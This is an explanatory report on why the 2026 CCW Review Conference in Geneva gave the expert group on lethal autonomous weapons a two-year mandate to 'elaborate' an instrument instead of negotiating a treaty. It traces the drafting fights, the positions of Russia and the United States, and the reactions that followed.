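Voting for the resolution does not commit a government to negotiating a treaty. Assembly resolutions of this sort are recommendations that CCW parties do not have to follow. The word "instrument" also leaves open whether the result would be binding, so a government that prefers voluntary guidelines could vote yes. The CCW has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 supporters were not parties and had no say in the decision they were recommending.

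The number of governments that had offered to negotiate is a better measure. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Of these, 66 were CCW parties, just over half of the membership. Some other states may have been willing without announcing it, so the count probably understates support, but it is less than half of the 163. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, three weeks after the committee vote, the CCW's Review Conference agreed to more talks but made no firm commitment to rein in the weapons.

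*Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), helps explain how governments with such different aims could vote the same way. Blanchard and Goussac held confidential interviews with officials from all the UN's regional groups. They found that governments weigh many things when deciding what to support, including how far new obligations should reach, when to act, whether to proceed in small steps, which states would take part and what is possible at home. Governments rarely explain this in multilateral meetings, so the debate may appear, "falsely", to offer only a choice between negotiating a treaty and not negotiating one.

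Two governments could both vote for an "instrument" and want different things. One might want a CCW protocol that bans weapons that target people, while the other might want a political declaration that restates the law of war, after a few more years of talks. The vote total would not show the difference. Blanchard and Goussac recommended that states wanting any kind of instrument, binding or not, build on the expert group's draft, whatever forum they preferred. That would at least let governments debate particular rules before they settled the form.

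Because the interviews were confidential, readers cannot check which governments hold the more nuanced views. The study also appeared before the United States began voting against the resolutions. By October 2026 the immediate question, whether the CCW should start negotiations, was close to a yes or no. Governments could still have had different reasons for refusing, but under the consensus rule a single refusal was enough to block negotiations.

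## Why did the Geneva talks stop short of treaty negotiations in 2026?

Russia would not accept a mandate that contained the word "negotiate", and the CCW's consensus rule allowed a single state to block it. The Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, instead gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. Most states at the conference wanted a treaty mandate but gave it up piece by piece on the last night, hoping to win over Russia and the United States.

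### A mandate that left the legal form open

CCW parties set the expert group's task in November 2023, five months before the Vienna conference. Their decision, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), gave the group until 2026 to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An element could be a definition, a ban or a duty to test a weapon. The group did not have to decide whether the elements would go into a treaty or voluntary guidelines, so governments that opposed a treaty could help write them.

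In his address to the Vienna conference, *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called this mandate "more specific and ambitious" than earlier ones. "We can't work miracles", he said, but he believed tangible progress was possible and reminded the audience that the important actors all took part in the group. Delegations had disagreed widely at the first session, in March 2024. Some insisted on a precise definition of the weapons, others were content with a general description, and a few thought the group needed neither.

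In den Bosch sorted the legal questions into three "boxes": how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, what practical measures would ensure compliance, and whether, given those answers, states need new law. That order suited governments that wanted no new law, because they could always argue that the first two boxes were unfinished.

From the second session of 2024, the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that in den Bosch revised as the talks went on. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Brazil spoke for 47 countries, and Algeria made a similar call on behalf of the African parties.

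### What the September report lost

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its members had finally agreed on a description of the weapons. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the UN documents, summarises the description as covering systems that combine a weapon with technological components, can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening, and can kill. It excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing, so an ordinary guided missile fired at a ship that the crew has chosen would not be covered.

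The report also lists measures for complying with the law of war. Armed forces should use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target, the duration and the area as appropriate, and be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too readily. People remain responsible for an attack. Much of this resembles the conditions Austria proposed in 2024, but it is softer and not binding.

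A week later delegations told the Review Conference's preparatory committee what was missing. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, records complaints from Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, Panama and Switzerland. Their lists overlap:

- Every earlier version of the draft had referred to the need for reliable and predictable weapons whose use investigators can trace afterwards. Brazil said the final text dropped all of these references.
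- Ireland missed two things that had still been in the chair's draft of 5 June, the role of ethical perspectives and the legal review of weapons after modification.
- Norway had wanted a person to authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or targets.
- A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had broad support throughout the three years, according to the ICRC, but did not survive into the final text.

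The missing review clause matters most for weapons that armies update often. For example, lawyers might approve a drone that recognises tanks, and a year later engineers might retrain its software to recognise lorries too. The drone would look the same, but it may now attack civilian vehicles. A clause on modifications would have required the army to repeat the review. Without one, each government decides for itself whether the change is large enough to need a new review.

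Austria blamed "a few delegations" for proposing "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, named the United States and Russia, and repeated what someone familiar with the talks had told the Washington Post: "It was death by a thousand paper cuts." The American delegate instead said the group had run out of time to agree on some topics, including when and how states should review modified weapons. That explanation is plausible for modifications, a technical subject on which France also wanted more expert work, but less so for predictability, if that had been in every draft since 2024.

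Delegations disagreed about whether the two-tier approach had survived. France and Spain said that the report followed it, while Cuba listed it among the losses. Both were partly right. The ICRC saw a structure of prohibitions and restrictions in the group's work, but said that the report mostly restated general principles of existing law and gave little specific guidance to the people who develop and use the weapons.

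Austria said the level of ambition "remained quite below our expectations", but that the elements were a solid basis for the next step. It warned that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". The ICRC made the same point, telling delegates that the group's mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done" and that only a negotiation could sensibly follow.

### Competing plans for 2027 and after

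The expert group had recommended only that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Several governments had drafted mandates by the time the conference opened. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted the most ambitious one in October. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee on the subject, then proposed a slower one on 23 October. The table compares both drafts with the American proposal and the final decision, using figures from 日本時事新聞 and Løvold.

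| Mandate | Text to produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria and six others | draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | non-binding text | first version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | instrument, legal form open | 2028 | 10 a year |

Britain, France and Germany took a middle position, favouring negotiations that left the legal form open. In September France had said that it could support a mandate to negotiate "a future instrument", but would work with everyone to find one that could win consensus.

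In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that a non-binding text would be best because states could apply it without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. In September its delegate had emphasized unfinished work, citing issues on which "the group simply needs more time". He wanted the next mandate to continue "further elaborating and clarifying" how the law of war applies. The American delegation had called negotiations premature for nearly the same reason in New York in 2023, and the expert group had since spent three years on the question.

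Russia had a more fundamental objection. Its delegate told the preparatory committee, through an interpreter, that Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". He said that autonomous weapons had "big advantages" for compliance with humanitarian law, and that the forms of human control "should be left up to states to decide". Russia supported a new mandate for the expert group, but wanted the group to be "a forum for discussions".

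Much of the disagreement was about whether states have to settle the difficult questions before they negotiate or can settle them by negotiating. Austria and its six partners wanted to deal with the remaining issues in negotiations rather than in another round of discussion. Norway pointed out that the CCW's talks on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s, which led to the convention's most recent protocol, had combined a negotiating mandate with meetings of technical experts. Singapore answered that a "premature" treaty would not be the "gold standard" many hoped for, since it could hardly work without the states that build the weapons. India also wanted more time for deliberation. States other than Russia and the United States therefore had doubts too, though not all of them went as far as those two.

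### The final night

Russia objected to the agenda on the conference's opening Monday, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The treaty's supporters still had a strong position on paper. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the halfway point, and a clear majority backed Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028.

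The most detailed account of what happened next is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The drafting took place behind closed doors, and Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that supports new legal rules. But the article quotes the successive drafts, and the last one is consistent with what other outlets reported.

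By Thursday evening, delegations had put square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, around all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". A sentence on the purpose of the text now suggested that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

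On Friday afternoon, a compromise draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is itself a framework. During the night, the wording went back to "protocol". The next version proposed an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions but that states would presume to be a protocol. The version after that dropped the presumption and proposed an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements".

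At about two in the morning, the draft mandate on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The delegates came out with an agreement at 4:30, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

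Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in the headline, but in this account only Russia refuses the two o'clock text. It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted it, and the final document does not name the states that objected to anything. The United States had certainly argued for a non-binding result, and it got a text that permits one, but the evidence that it alone would have blocked a negotiating mandate is weaker than the evidence against Russia.

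### What the wording changed

The edits changed what the expert group has to write and how easily a government can later say the group has done its job, but they did not change what armed forces may legally do today.

The switch from "protocol" to "instrument" meant the talks no longer had to produce a treaty. A protocol to the CCW is a treaty, and it binds only the parties that join it. The protocol on blinding laser weapons, for example, had 111 parties in May 2026, fewer than the convention itself. An instrument can be a protocol, but it can also be a political declaration or guidelines, which a government could ignore without breaking the law.

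"Elaborate" and "negotiate" differ less than the argument over the wording suggests. With either verb, the group would have worked by consensus, so Russia could have rejected the finished text, and no state would have had to ratify it. But states that agree to negotiate accept from the outset that they are bargaining over commitments, while states that elaborate a text can treat the work as expert drafting and put off the question of commitment. Russia may have wanted to avoid approving negotiations and then having to block the resulting treaty.

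Losing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" may prove the most damaging change for Austria and its partners. The phrase roughly describes the two tiers and echoes the CCW's full title, which refers to "Prohibitions or Restrictions" on certain weapons. The group can now fulfil its mandate with a text that only restates the law of war, which would have been incomplete if the phrase had stayed in.

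### The mandate as adopted

According to 日本時事新聞, the final document requires the expert group to produce, by consensus, an instrument whose nature the parties have not decided in advance. The instrument must specify the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to lethal autonomous weapons, and ways to implement them. The group will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states carry it out, and whether states need to codify and develop the law. These three questions almost exactly match the three boxes that in den Bosch described in Vienna two and a half years earlier.

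The group will meet for ten days a year. Its 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and the chair will brief the CCW parties at their annual meeting on 10 to 12 November. In 2028 the group must submit a report recommending what legal form the text should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the September elements and approved one new full-time post in the convention's small support unit.

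The new mandate goes further than the previous one, which only required the group to assemble elements of an instrument. The group now has to write the instrument itself, in two years instead of three. It must also recommend a legal form, so it will have to consider a treaty by 2028. But the group adopts its report by consensus, so any state that opposes a protocol can block a recommendation for one.

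### Progress or failure?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". According to an Associated Press report on ABC News, she also spoke of a glass "half full or half empty" because Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. The mandate offers some support for the hopeful reading, since a protocol is still possible. Tired negotiators told NPR that the agreement was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still function.

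The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate, but was encouraged that an overwhelming majority had spoken in favour of one. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds repeated the ethical objection to letting an algorithm decide who dies: "That's not something that you can fix with better technology." On 3 December the organisation's law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, which calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Governments have been much less willing to accept that ban than the one on unpredictable weapons, which they had nonetheless failed to keep in September.

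Campaigners were angrier. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement" and complained that states had settled for just talking about the issue. That slightly understates the mandate, because the group has to deliver a text. The complaint reflects a fear of delay. Tegmark's colleague Anna Hehir told NPR that some autonomous weapons are already easy for criminals as well as armies to buy or build, and that she expected them to spread while the talks continue.

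Løvold concluded that states serious about protections against these weapons "will now have to pursue them elsewhere". That argument is stronger now than it was in 2024, because treaty supporters in Geneva had a clear majority, an agreed set of elements and a draft mandate, and still could not begin negotiations. But some of the governments Løvold would need want to keep the subject within the CCW. South Africa, which asked for a clear negotiating mandate in September, warned in the same speech against moving the subject outside the convention. Brazil thought the CCW offered the best path, but said a protocol could not be "indefinitely postponed".

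States could also start negotiations within the CCW. In August, Stop Killer Robots raised the possibility of a proposal under the convention's own articles, and in September Panama suggested that states explore Article 8. That article lets any party propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference open to all states. But the conference must adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which diplomats adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could therefore open negotiations without Russia's permission but might still need Russia's agreement to finish them.
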